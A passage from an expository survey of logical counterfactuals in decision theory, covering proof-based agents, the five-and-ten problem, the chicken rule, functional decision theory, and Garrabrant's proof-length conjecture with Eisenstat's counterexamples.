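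Proof search has succeeded with programs that have access to each other's code. Arbital describes FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. By Löb's theorem, two FairBots both find a proof and cooperate, although it may seem equally possible for both to find none and defect. A more selective program, PrudentBot, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against a program that always cooperates, and never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

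But the method requires a provable outcome for each policy, which is a problem when the environment is random or contains other agents searching for proofs about this one. It can also do badly when every proof is available. In a game Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. A human who knows only that UDT is a powerful predictor writes 9, expecting UDT to foresee this and write 1. UDT does, so it gets $1 and the human gets $9, even though UDT is the better predictor.

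### The program that always outputs Low

The most serious failure comes from explosion. Let A() be a program that always returns Low. Of the three possible policies, E() returns 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low, so High is the best.

PA can easily prove that A() is not Med, since the program's only instruction is to return Low. It therefore proves "if A() = Med then E() = 3", because a conditional with a false antecedent is true. When the algorithm searches for the outcome 3, it finds proofs for both High and Med, and returns whichever of the two it tries first.

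Soares and Fallenstein ask whether it makes sense to say what would happen if this program "chose" High, or whether a rock with "Low" written on it is also an agent. The program f is hardly more of an agent than the rock, but a theory of logical counterfactuals should work for simple programs too, not only for those that really choose.

The search is more reliable when A() is the search algorithm itself. Suppose it returned a policy π only because PA had proved that A() is not π. Then A() would be π, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA proves only truths, the algorithm never acts on such a proof. More generally, if it returns π because PA proved that A() being π leads to outcome o, then o happens, since A() is π. Soares and Fallenstein credit the result to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2014), who showed that the algorithm finds the best policy among those with a provable outcome.

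### The five-and-ten problem

This protection depends on how the agent searches. Return to the agent with the two notes. Let U() be a program that returns 5 if A() = 5 and 10 if A() = 10. Suppose the programmer is inclined to take the ten but wants the agent to take the five if that is provably better. The possible amounts are 0, 5 and 10, and the agent again has a halting oracle:

1. For each pair of amounts with x greater than y, check whether PA proves "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y".
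2. If PA proves any of these sentences, take the five.
3. Otherwise, take the ten.

Let S be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". S is one of the sentences the agent checks, so if PA proves S, the agent takes the five, even though the ten is worth more. Then U() = 5, which makes the first half of S true. The second half is also true, because its antecedent is false. So if PA proves S, S is true.

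PA can carry out this argument itself, because it uses only the code of the two programs. PA therefore proves "if □S then S", and by Löb's theorem it proves S. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

This is the five-and-ten problem, and it arises without any error in logic. S is true, but the conditional "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" is a spurious counterfactual. It holds only because the agent doesn't take the ten, and the agent doesn't take the ten because it has proved S. PA also proves the sensible conditional "if A() = 10 then U() = 10", but this doesn't change the choice because the agent has already found a reason to take the five.

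If the agent had first looked for a proof that the ten was better, it would have found one and taken the ten. But that helps little if the programmer doesn't know in advance which option is better. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm avoids this problem by searching for proofs of the highest outcome first, so it finds "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" before it reaches any proof about getting 5.

### The chicken rule

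A more direct remedy is to stop PA from proving that the agent won't take some action. The chicken rule adds a step at the beginning of the agent's program:

- For each action in turn, check whether PA proves that the agent does not take it. If so, take that action immediately.

The name comes from the game of chicken, since the agent threatens to take an action if PA proves that it won't. If PA did prove this about an action, the agent would take the first such action on its list and make the theorem false. So if PA proves only truths, it never rules out an available action, and the agent never has to carry out the threat.

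Suppose the agent with the two notes checks the five first and then the ten. If PA proved S, it would prove both that taking the ten gives 0 and that it gives 10, and therefore that the agent does not take the ten. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the ten, unless PA had already ruled out the five. The old argument relied on the agent taking the five in response to a proof of S, so it no longer works, and the agent takes the ten. The rule also ensures that PA never proves two different payoffs for one action, since PA would then prove that the agent does not take that action.

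However, the rule needs the oracle. A real program can check proofs only up to some length, and because its run is finite, PA can always trace that run and prove which actions the program does not take. The rule guarantees only that such a proof is longer than the search limit. Spurious counterfactuals are therefore still provable, but with longer proofs, which suggests judging counterfactuals by the length of their proofs.

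The rule also makes the agent hard to predict. If PA could prove that the agent takes the ten, it could also prove that the agent does not take the five. So PA cannot prove which note the agent takes, and neither can an opponent who reasons only in PA. We know that the agent takes the ten because we assume that PA proves no falsehoods, which PA cannot prove about itself. The unpredictability is a drawback when the agent would benefit from being predictable.

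The chicken rule also doesn't help with other programs. The program that always returns Low has no such rule, so PA can still prove that it doesn't return Med, and any program that evaluates it will still find that Med leads to the best outcome.

The rule blocks proofs that an action won't happen, but what PA proves would follow from that action may still not be sensible. The agent could take the five only if PA had proved that it wouldn't. PA could then also prove that the rule applied and that the agent does take the five, which is a contradiction. PA therefore proves "if A() = 5, then PA is inconsistent", although we wouldn't ordinarily say that taking the smaller note would make arithmetic inconsistent. The later problem called Troll Bridge gives the agent an environment where this conclusion affects the payoff.

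### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory, or FDT, turns choosing an algorithm's output into a general theory of rational choice. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) starts with two working calculators on opposite sides of the world, which both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither answer causes the other, but both depend on the same mathematical function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence, and it includes causal dependence as a special case. When an FDT agent imagines making a different choice, it imagines changes in all and only the things that subjunctively depend on its decision function.

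Causal surgery and FDT give different answers to Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may also take an open box containing $1,000. Causal surgery leaves the contents of the closed box unchanged, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking one. FDT changes the output of the decision function, and the prediction changes with it. The expected value of taking one box is then 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and that of taking both is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

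To state this generally, Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator "true" that takes a logical sentence and updates the agent's probabilities to what they would be if the sentence were true. The agent would then choose the action a that gives the highest value of

E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a))

where E is the expected value, V is the agent's utility, P is its probability distribution and x is what it has observed. But they don't know how to define "true". So they give the agent a graph G that already shows how logical, mathematical and causal facts depend on one another, and use Pearl's operator for causal surgery, "do":

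E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

This is the graph-based version again, and the same part is missing. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out G may be the largest open problem in the study of FDT, and they are unsure whether Pearl's framework can solve it.

They also consider whether the agent could avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if it used a different decision function. This supposition is possible, since the agent could have been built with another function. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem models the function the agent actually has. To imagine the prediction changing too, the agent has to imagine her model of the old function behaving like the new one, which is again impossible.

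They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. They add that an agent needs only a narrow class of these conditionals, mostly about how predictions would change. The second point seems stronger. Nobody has proved or refuted the twin prime conjecture, so mathematicians can treat both answers as possible. But an FDT agent may be nearly certain which output it gives and still have to say what would have followed from another one.

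Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* replies that many accounts of causal decision theory also take their counterfactuals for granted, so FDT is no less formal than they are. This is a fair comparison with those accounts, but Pearl has a method for learning causal graphs from observation and experiment, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that no comparable method exists for subjunctive dependence.

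### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the FDT paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He rejects many of the theory's recommendations and raises three problems with the suppositions it relies on.

The first problem is explosion, the principle that a contradiction implies every statement. If FDT's suppositions work like those in a proof by contradiction, then supposing that FDT recommends taking both boxes implies both that the closed box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

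The second is about probability. After supposing that FDT gives an output it doesn't give, the agent presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the supposition is false. The agent is then certain of both the axioms and a supposition that contradicts them, which the laws of probability forbid. This also casts doubt on the FDT paper's claim that James Joyce's representation theorem, a standard theorem of causal decision theory, carries over to FDT.

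The third is about what to hold fixed. Suppose FDT actually gives one answer to problem P and another to problem P′. If we imagine it answering P differently, does its answer to P′ stay the same? If not, FDT might recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

The first two objections are decisive against an operator "true" that follows every logical consequence. They are weaker against the version with a graph, because surgery recomputes only the variables in the graph, and the graph may leave out the arithmetic that refutes the supposition. But the third objection applies directly to the graph, because FDT has no rule for deciding whether there is an arrow between the answers to P and P′.

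Schwarz asks why the agent could not suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a given action. This supposition is possible, since some agents do choose that action. The argument about different decision functions is a partial answer, because the supposition alone doesn't determine how a model of the agent's actual function would behave.

The replies under Schwarz's post mostly concern whether FDT agents do better. One commenter argued in 2019 that nearly all his cases where FDT does worse are logically impossible, since a perfect blackmailer would never blackmail an FDT agent. Schwarz answered that he had meant predictors who can make mistakes. In 2020 a commenter passed on another reply, that someone who faces blackmail might be only a hypothetical version of themselves in the blackmailer's reasoning. Schwarz found no argument there that this matters to rational choice. Neither reply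 explains how to suppose that a mathematical function has a different output.

### A logical do-operator

*Operationalizing FDT*, a later forum post, tries to specify both the surgery and the graph. It begins with Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem in which an agent is dying in the desert and a driver will take it to town only if she predicts that it will pay her on arrival. The rescue is worth 1,000 to the agent, and paying costs it 1. The question is whether the agent should pay once it is in town.

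For ordinary causal surgery, the agent's observations are never downstream of its action, because effects come later than their causes. In a logical graph, they can be. "The agent is in town" is downstream of "the agent's algorithm pays", because the driver's prediction depends on the algorithm. So there are two separate decisions to make about the operator. It may or may not cut the arrows into the changed node, and it may or may not forget the observed values of the nodes downstream:

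| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | Option 1: refuses to pay | Option 2: pays |
| Leave incoming arrows | Option 3: refuses to pay | Option 4: pays |

If the agent keeps the observation that it is in town, paying gives 999 and refusing gives 1,000, so it refuses. If it forgets the observation and recomputes it, paying still gives 999, but refusing gives 0, because the driver would have left it in the desert.

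The author is unsure whether option 2 or option 4 is better, though the final proposal uses option 2. The two options lead to different choices when an agent has somehow proved that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money has no influence on whether it dies. Option 4 leaves the incoming arrows in place and treats burning the money as good news, so the agent burns it. Option 2 cuts those arrows, so the agent keeps the $10.

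The post proposes building the graph from an intuitive guess about which logical facts depend on which, then testing the guess against the agent's probabilities. Causal graphs imply that certain variables are independent once we know the values of others, and a logical graph should pass the same tests. For example, if two players' actions depend only on a shared algorithm, then once we know the algorithm's output, learning one player's action should not change our probabilities for the other's.

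This approach has two difficulties. First, the tests don't always settle the direction of an arrow, since a graph with only an arrow from A to B fits the same probabilities as one with only an arrow from B to A. The author expects that a rich enough graph will usually contain further evidence about direction. Second, the tests require uncertainty. An agent that already knows that f(17) = 2 gives it probability 1, which makes f(17) trivially independent of everything else. To use the tests, the agent would have to return to an earlier state of knowledge, and the post leaves open how to forget a logical fact while remembering how it relates to others. One suggestion is to use an earlier stage of a logical inductor, an algorithm that improves its probabilities for mathematical sentences as it computes.

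The other suggestion compares proofs instead of relying on forgetting. Two facts would count as dependent if their shortest proofs share structure, so that proving both together takes less work than proving each separately. Because people often become confident of mathematical claims without proofs, the author would extend this to informal arguments. One commenter objected that shared structure can reveal only positive dependence. A proof of A never makes B harder to prove, because one can always ignore it, but learning that A is true can make B less probable. The author also wants to check that the resulting graphs match intuition, and says that a proper formalisation could not rely on the initial guess.

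## Short proofs as a test of what follows, from 2015

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives an absurd example of a spurious counterfactual, in which an agent's other action would have made Santa Claus appear. But a proof of such a conditional usually has to trace the agent's whole computation to show that it doesn't take the other action. A proof of a sensible conditional can omit this step, since it assumes the action and only derives the consequences. So perhaps the sensible conditionals are the ones with short proofs.

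### Garrabrant's conjecture

In May 2015, at a decision theory workshop run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scott Garrabrant made this conjecture about any two sentences φ and ψ:

If the shortest proof of "φ implies ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "φ implies not-ψ", then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ.

Let φ be f(17) = 1 and let ψ be "g returns 11". To prove that φ implies ψ, we replace f(17) with 1 in the code of g and add 10. To prove that φ implies not-ψ, we have to divide 17 by 5, either to refute φ or to find that g returns 12. If the input had a million digits, the division would take about a million steps and the addition would still take one, so the conjecture would give the answer we want.

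The conjecture gives no clear answer for 17 itself, because the division is so easy. By explosion, adding a few lines to a refutation of φ gives a proof of any conditional that starts with φ. So neither of the two proofs can be much longer than the shortest refutation of φ, and the conjecture can separate good consequences from bad ones only when φ is hard to refute.

Most people at the workshop expected the conjecture to be false until they looked for good counterexamples and found none. They started calling it the "trolljecture". It also agreed with cases where the right answer seemed clear. One such case involves 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true. If 3SAT had a fast algorithm, P would equal NP, which means that every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve. This conditional seems right whether or not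 P equals NP, and it has a known proof. A proof of the opposite conditional, that P would not equal NP if 3SAT had a fast algorithm, would show that 3SAT has no fast algorithm and so settle whether P equals NP. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, "the closed box is empty" seems to follow from "the agent takes both boxes", even for an agent that takes only one.

Garrabrant deliberately left the conjecture informal. Nobody had a formal definition of a legitimate counterfactual consequence, and a definition would solve many open problems, so he could only point to examples. He could have made "much shorter" precise by claiming that the conjecture holds for some computable function of the lengths, but no single pair of sentences could refute that claim. For the time being, he suggested reading "much shorter" as "half as long".

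Garrabrant also chose not to specify a formal system. PA might have no proof of "φ implies not-ψ" while a stronger system has a very short one, and that short proof might be why we think ψ would not follow. He didn't want such a pair to count as a counterexample. He also didn't offer the conjecture as a definition, since it gives only a sufficient condition. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes a decision theory based on proof search, and the conjecture would have explained when to trust the conditionals that such a search finds.

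### Eisenstat's counterexample

The conjecture failed on a short pair of programs, which Sam Eisenstat presented in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Both need a halting oracle, because one searches through all PA proofs and the other has to know whether PA is consistent:

- U() returns 5 if A() is not 1. If A() = 1, it returns 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if PA is inconsistent.
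- A() returns 1 if PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10". Otherwise it returns 2.

We believe that PA is consistent, so it seems that the agent would get 10 if it took action 1. But PA proves that it would get 0. To see why, let B be the sentence "A() = 1 and U() is not 0", and let T be the theory that adds B to PA. We can reason in T as follows:

1. If PA were inconsistent, U() would be 0, since A() = 1. So PA is consistent.
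2. A() returns 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10".
3. PA can check that proof and follow the code of A(), so PA also proves A() = 1.
4. From steps 2 and 3, PA proves that A() = 1 and U() = 10. It therefore proves B.
5. PA is consistent and proves B, so it does not prove not-B. Adding B to PA therefore produces no contradiction, which means that T is consistent.

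T has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that, so T is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes B, which means that PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 0".

PA does not prove the opposite conditional, "if A() = 1 then U() is not 0". If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent's search would succeed, A() would return 1 and U() would return 0. PA can prove this, so if it also proved the opposite conditional, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

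One conditional therefore has a proof and its opposite has none. PA cannot prove that action 1 gives 10, because it would then prove two different payoffs for action 1, and so prove that the agent doesn't take it, even though the agent's search had succeeded. The agent actually takes action 2 and gets 5. By the conjecture, if it had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and PA would have been inconsistent, since that is the only way for U() to return 0.

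Eisenstat limits the agent's search to proofs of length n, which answers the objection that a proof that doesn't exist has no length to compare. The argument that action 1 gives 0 still works, and its length grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n, roughly the number of digits in n. PA can now also prove that action 1 gives 10, with a proof that traces the agent's run and shows that it doesn't take action 1. But every such proof is longer than n, because the agent would have found any proof of length n or less and taken action 1. The difference in length between the two proofs grows without limit as n grows.

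Garrabrant's reservation about stronger systems still applies. If we add "PA is consistent" to PA as an axiom, we can prove in a few lines that action 1 gives 10, which is why we reject the answer 0. So the counterexample refutes the conjecture for proofs in PA, but a defender could still look for a better set of axioms.

### Reasoning backwards from an action

A defender could also deny that 10 is the right answer, a reply Eisenstat considered when he first described an example of this kind. Counterfactuals may depend on what the reasoner knows. We know that PA is consistent whatever the agent does, but PA doesn't prove it, so someone who reasons only in PA might be entitled to conclude that taking action 1 would lead to 0.

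He was not convinced. If PA lacked information, one would expect it to leave the payoff undecided. Instead, PA proves a definite answer, as if the agent's choice controlled the consistency of arithmetic. One commenter suggested accepting this, saying the agent could consistently believe that freely choosing the action would make PA inconsistent. The commenter mostly didn't believe this either, but thought it made the answer a little more defensible.

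Eisenstat later argued that the intuition doesn't have to be strong, because even someone who divides their belief between 0 and 10 should be surprised by a theory that is certain of 0. He also located the problem in step 2 of the proof, which infers from the action that the agent's search succeeded. The search causes the action, so this step reasons from an effect to its cause. The inference is logically valid, but causal surgery would cut the arrow from the search to the action before working out what follows.

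This diagnosis seems right for his example. Whether PA is consistent helps to determine what the agent does, and the action shouldn't determine whether PA is consistent. But we can't simply forbid reasoning backwards. Suppose two programs have different code but often rely on the same mathematical facts. To conclude that the second would have acted differently if the first had, we may have to reason from the first program's action back to those facts, and then forward to the second program's action. A ban would remove some of the dependence that logical counterfactuals were meant to capture, unless a graph already contained the right arrow between the programs.

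Provable implication also differs from surgery in a more general way. David Galles and Judea Pearl proposed three axioms in 1998 for causal counterfactuals. Translated into sentences, they are:

- Effectiveness: if x were true, x would be true.
- Composition: if w would be true under the supposition x, then adding w to the supposition doesn't change what else would be true.
- Reversibility: if x and w together would lead to y, and x and y together would lead to w, then x alone would lead to y.

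If "x would lead to y" means that PA proves "x implies y", the first two axioms always hold, but reversibility can fail. For example, let x be 1 + 1 = 2, and let y and w be two different statements that PA is consistent. PA proves that, given x, y and w imply each other, but it does not prove that x alone implies either of them. In an acyclic causal graph, y and w could not each depend on the other.

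### When a graph or an ordering is possible

Logical counterfactuals may still fit an acyclic graph, but one that provable implication does not describe. *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* works out what this would require. In the post, a world is any set of arithmetical sentences, consistent or not, and C(φ) is the world we would get by correctly supposing φ. Nobody has a definition of C, so the post assumes only that φ is true in C(φ), and that C(φ) is the actual world if φ is actually true.

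One way to describe C is to give every world a score, with no ties, and let C(φ) be the highest-scoring world where φ is true. Stalnaker's closest world works like this. The other way is to arrange sentences in an acyclic graph. C(φ) can then differ from the actual world on a sentence only if a chain of arrows leads from φ to that sentence and every sentence along the chain also has a different truth value than in the actual world.

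The post proves that C fits some scoring of worlds exactly when it fits some acyclic graph. Both are possible exactly when C has no nontrivial cycle. A cycle is a list of sentences where supposing each one makes the next one true, and supposing the last makes the first true. It is nontrivial if these suppositions don't all lead to the same world.

The case of two sentences shows why a score rules out nontrivial cycles. If ψ is true in C(φ), then C(φ) is one of the worlds where ψ is true, so C(ψ) must score at least as high. If φ is also true in C(ψ), the same reasoning shows that C(φ) must score at least as high as C(ψ). The scores are therefore equal, and since no two worlds can tie, the worlds are the same. For example, f(17) = 1 and f(17) + 1 = 2 would each follow from the other, which is allowed as long as both suppositions lead to the same world.

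A single nontrivial cycle among the correct counterfactuals would therefore rule out both approaches. The post leaves open whether there is one. If there isn't, the theorem guarantees that a graph exists but doesn't help us find one. The graph in the proof has a node for every counterfactual world, so we would have to know C before we could draw it.

A comment under the post suggests a more practical graph. We run a particular theorem prover and, when it first proves a sentence, draw arrows to that sentence from the earlier sentences used in the last step of the proof. This graph has no cycles, because every arrow leads from an earlier theorem to a later one. It also gives each theorem one set of parents, even though the theorem has infinitely many proofs. When we suppose φ, we allow changes only to sentences downstream of not-φ.

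Supposing f(17) = 1 can then change what g returns only if the prover's first proof of "g returns 12" relied on f. So the answer depends on which theorem prover we choose, even though they all eventually prove the same theorems.

The commenter also noticed that the graph contains only true sentences, so we still need to work out which false ones would replace them. We can't do this by running the prover on φ, because it will eventually find a contradiction and then prove everything. The graph can also miss changes that ought to happen. For example, a prover might show by a general argument that every prime above 2 is odd, without considering 17 separately. If 17 were an even prime, the general statement would surely be false, but on this graph it is not downstream of anything about 17. Another commenter asked how single arrows could represent a rule with two premises, a difficulty Bunthut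 also met.

### Scores for inconsistent axioms

A later MIRI workshop produced a revised conjecture, based on the observation that we expect 10 in Eisenstat's example because we hold the consistency of PA fixed. So we can take PA, add the axiom "PA is consistent", and then add A() = 1. The result is contradictory, because PA and "PA is consistent" together prove that the agent doesn't take action 1. But the contradiction takes some work to find, and we may learn something from shorter proofs.

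Let S be a set of axioms that a program can list. The distance d_S(φ) is the length of the shortest proof of φ from S, or infinity if there is no proof. The score of φ is then:

ν_S(φ) = d_S(not-φ) / (d_S(not-φ) + d_S(φ))

For example, if φ has a proof of length 100 and not-φ has one of length 900, the score of φ is 900/1000 = 0.9 and the score of not-φ is 0.1. The score is meant as something like the probability that φ would be true if the axioms were. If S proves φ and doesn't prove not-φ, the score of φ is 1. The score is more interesting when S is inconsistent and proves both.

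In Eisenstat's example, the new axioms give a short proof that U() = 10, using the code of U(), A() = 1 and the consistency of PA. The shortest known proof that U() = 0 is much longer because it uses Gödel's second theorem. U() = 10 therefore scores close to 1 and U() = 0 scores close to 0, provided that nobody has overlooked a short proof of U() = 0.

The revised conjecture generalises this. Let PA+1 be PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, let PA+2 be PA+1 with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. To evaluate action a, we take PA+N for some sufficiently large N, add A() = a, and score each possible payoff. The conjecture is that the correct payoff is the one with a high score. It applies to agents and universes whose behaviour depends on what such theories can prove. It describes how an outside observer should evaluate the agent, not how the agent should choose.

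We can show that two different payoffs never both get a score close to 1. Let D be the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction, and let r be the length of the shortest proof that the payoffs u and u′ are different numbers. Proofs that U() = u and that U() = u′, together with the proof that u and u′ differ, make up a proof of a contradiction. So, ignoring a few connecting steps:

d(U() = u) + d(U() = u′) + r ≥ D

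At least one of the first two distances is therefore (D − r)/2 or more. A contradiction proves everything, so the distance to the negation of that payoff is at most D. The payoff's score is then at most:

D / (D + (D − r)/2) = 2D / (3D − r)

If r is small compared with D, this is about 2/3. For example, D = 900 and r = 30 give 1800/2670, or about 0.67. So both payoffs can score about 2/3, but they cannot both score much higher.

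Even so, the scores are not quite probabilities. If they were, the scores of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not-ψ" would add up to the score of φ. This is approximately true when φ, ψ or the negation of either has a proof much shorter than D, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose D = 600, φ has a proof of length 300, and an unrelated sentence θ has one of length 200. If ψ is "φ and θ", its proof has length 500. Assuming these proofs have nothing in common and the negations of φ and ψ have no proofs shorter than D, φ scores 600/900, or about 0.67. "φ and ψ" scores 600/1100, or about 0.55, and "φ and not-ψ" scores at least 200/800 = 0.25. The last two scores add up to at least about 0.80, which is more than φ's 0.67.

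The score is also not very informative when a contradiction has a short proof. It always lies between 1/(D + 2) and (D + 1)/(D + 2), so if the shortest contradiction had length 8, no sentence could score below 0.1 or above 0.9. This seems reasonable for the supposition that 1 + 1 = 3, since it is hard to imagine what the rest of mathematics would be like. But mathematicians reasoned sensibly in naive set theory before they noticed that Russell's paradox gives a short proof of its inconsistency. The score doesn't reflect this, because d measures the length of the shortest proof whether or not anyone has found it.

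### A second counterexample

Eisenstat soon refuted the revised conjecture too. Let X be an arithmetical sentence that is hard to settle, such as a claim about an extremely distant digit of π. More precisely, neither X nor not-X should have a proof shorter than some large number L, even if we add to PA the axiom that everything PA proves is true. The programs are:

- U() returns 5 if A() is not a. If A() = a, it returns 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false.
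- A() returns a if PA has a proof shorter than L of "if A() = a then U() = 10". Otherwise it returns b.

The search fails, so the agent takes action b and gets 5. If it had taken action a, its payoff should have depended on X.

We now add the axioms "everything PA proves is true" and A() = a. Since A() = a, the agent's search must have succeeded, so PA proves "if A() = a then U() = 10". Since everything PA proves is true, U() = 10. This proof is very short, and it works whether X is true or false. A proof of U() = 0 would also prove not-X, so it should be much longer. Eisenstat argues for this last step only informally, because the false axiom A() = a might allow a shorter proof, though it seems unlikely to help prove an unrelated claim about π. The score therefore favours 10 even when X is false and the payoff should be 0.

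This example was first aimed at a stronger form of the conjecture, which uses axioms about truth instead of consistency, but the revised conjecture's author accepted that the original form also fails. One commenter first thought 10 was the right answer, but later agreed that an agent's action shouldn't tell us whether an unrelated mathematical claim is true. They still kept the conjecture as the best available candidate because related algorithms seemed to require some backward reasoning.

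As before, the failure occurs because a short proof leads from the action back to the search that produced it, and then to facts the action could not have influenced. Stronger axioms corrected the result in Eisenstat's first example, but they don't prevent such proofs, and in the second example the axiom about truth makes the proof shorter.

### Counterfactual induction

Another series of posts, on counterfactual induction, builds proof length into a market. The market is modelled on the logical inductor, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Logical Induction* and which prices mathematical sentences like shares. Conditional probability would be the usual way to get a counterfactual from such prices, but once an inductor gives an antecedent a probability near zero, traders can distort the probabilities conditional on it very cheaply. Counterfactual induction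 therefore treats the value of φ under the supposition A as basic, instead of dividing one probability by another.

A is a finite set of sentences that may contradict each other. The first idea was to compare two lengths:

V_A(φ) = (length of the shortest contradiction from A and φ) / (length of the shortest contradiction from A)

If refuting A takes 1,000 steps but refuting A and φ together takes only 100, φ gets the value 0.1, because it fits badly with A. But if φ is unrelated to A, adding φ or not-φ doesn't shorten the refutation. Both then get the value 1, although the two values should add up to 1.

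So the ratio became an upper limit on the value. The denominator also had to change. Suppose φ and ψ are opposites, but it takes a long argument in elementary logic to show this. If A with φ takes 100 steps to refute, A with ψ also takes 100 and A alone takes 500, each value is at most 0.2, and again they can't add up to 1. The revised denominator counts the steps needed to refute A when one sentence that follows from A by elementary logic can be used without proof. If that sentence is "φ or ψ", refuting A takes at most 200 steps, and each limit rises to at least 0.5.

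A valuation V_A is then any assignment of numbers from 0 to 1 that satisfies these conditions:

1. No sentence exceeds its limit from proof length.
2. Sentences that elementary logic shows to be equivalent, given A, have the same value.
3. V_A(φ) + V_A(not-φ) = 1.
4. V_A(A) = 1.
5. V_A(φ or ψ) is at most V_A(φ) + V_A(ψ).

When φ and ψ exclude each other, probabilities would make the two sides of condition 5 equal, but valuations allow the left side to be smaller. For example, suppose exactly one of four outcomes happens. Under conditions 3 to 5, every single outcome, every pair and every group of three can have the value 1/2. The values of the four groups of three then add up to 2. In any probability distribution, the probabilities of those groups add up to 3, because each outcome belongs to three of them. If a market's share prices were probabilities, a trader could sell one share in each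 group for a total of 3, pay out 2 and keep the difference. The market therefore has to use valuations as its prices too.

*Counterfactual Induction Lemma 4* restates the conditions for sets of worlds and adds monotonicity, which means that if every world in A where E holds is also one where F holds, then V_A(E) is at most V_A(F). Proof lengths don't have to satisfy this condition, because a complicated sentence can be harder to refute than a simpler one that it implies, but the prices still can. Monotonicity also implies that V_A(E) depends only on the part of E inside A. The set of all worlds therefore has the same value as A, which is 1, so the empty set has the value 0.

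*Counterfactual Induction Algorithm Sketch Fixpoint Proof* aims to show that suitable prices exist by using Kakutani's theorem, which gives conditions under which a map from points to sets of points has a point that lies in its own set. The proof would find such a point among the possible prices, then show that traders can earn only a tiny amount at prices close to it. This would give an inductor based on proof length, but it has not been proved that the lengths always allow a valuation. The author showed that the first four conditions can be satisfied together when A has no contradiction in elementary logic, and was fairly confident about the fifth but had not proved it.

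A market may price the wrong thing even if traders cannot exploit it. Suppose A contains the axioms used in Eisenstat's second counterexample. These axioms quickly prove U() = 10, so adding U() = 0 quickly leads to a contradiction, while reaching a contradiction without it presumably takes far longer. The limit on the value of U() = 0 is therefore close to 0, even if X is false. Traders have no reason to correct this, because the market pays them according to proof length.

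### Choosing a proof system

All these definitions depend on how we count the length of a proof. Adding a known theorem to the axioms, as mathematicians in effect do whenever they cite one, doesn't change which theorems can be proved, but it can make their shortest proofs much shorter. If Gödel's second theorem were an axiom, the contradiction in Eisenstat's first example would be much easier to reach, and the score of 10 would no longer be so close to 1. Counterfactual induction also requires a method of counting under which refutations of φ and of ψ combine into a refutation of "φ or ψ" that is no longer than the two together.

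Another proposal treated proof length as a kind of time, in which facts with short proofs come before facts with long ones, and a fact can influence only later facts. A critic replied that delaying every proof of a sum by one step would probably work just as well, and that such an order is a property of how a particular agent learns theorems, not of mathematics itself. Eisenstat also found it absurd that there should be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122.

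Garrabrant's *An Approach to Logical Counterfactuals Inspired by the Demski Prior*, from July 2015, tries to keep the benefits of short proofs without measuring any. To evaluate what would follow from φ, it builds up a theory at random:

1. Start with a theory that contains only φ. This requires φ to be consistent on its own, without the axioms of arithmetic.
2. Draw a sentence at random. Shorter sentences are more likely, with each extra bit of length halving the chance.
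3. Add the sentence if it is true of the natural numbers and consistent with the theory so far. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 forever. The probability of ψ given φ is the chance that the final theory implies ψ.

With probability 1, the final theory settles every sentence, so these numbers are probabilities. If φ implies ψ by a simple proof and ψ is complicated, the process will probably accept the simple axioms in that proof before it draws any sentence about ψ. The theory then implies ψ. Garrabrant therefore thought it plausible that the method would agree with the spirit of his conjecture, but warned that his intuitions about it might be very wrong. No program can carry out step 3 as written, because it requires knowing every arithmetical truth. He suggested using PA or a random complete theory in place of the truth.

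When f(17) = 1 is assumed, the result depends on the order of the draws. If the process first accepts "g returns f(17) + 10" and the relevant facts about addition, the theory implies that g returns 11, and the process later rejects "g returns 12". If it first accepts "g returns 12" and those facts about addition, it has to reject the definition of g instead. The result no longer depends on the method for carrying out proofs, but it does depend on how sentences are encoded, because a sentence that is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times more likely to come up on each draw.

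## Reasoners uncertain about logic, from 2016

Someone who hasn't tried to factor 3,871 can sensibly ask what would follow if it were prime, because as far as they know it could be. So perhaps "if A were true, B would be true" means that a reasoner who hasn't worked out whether A is true gives B a high probability given A. This probability is well defined as long as A's probability is above zero, so explosion isn't a problem until the reasoner refutes A.

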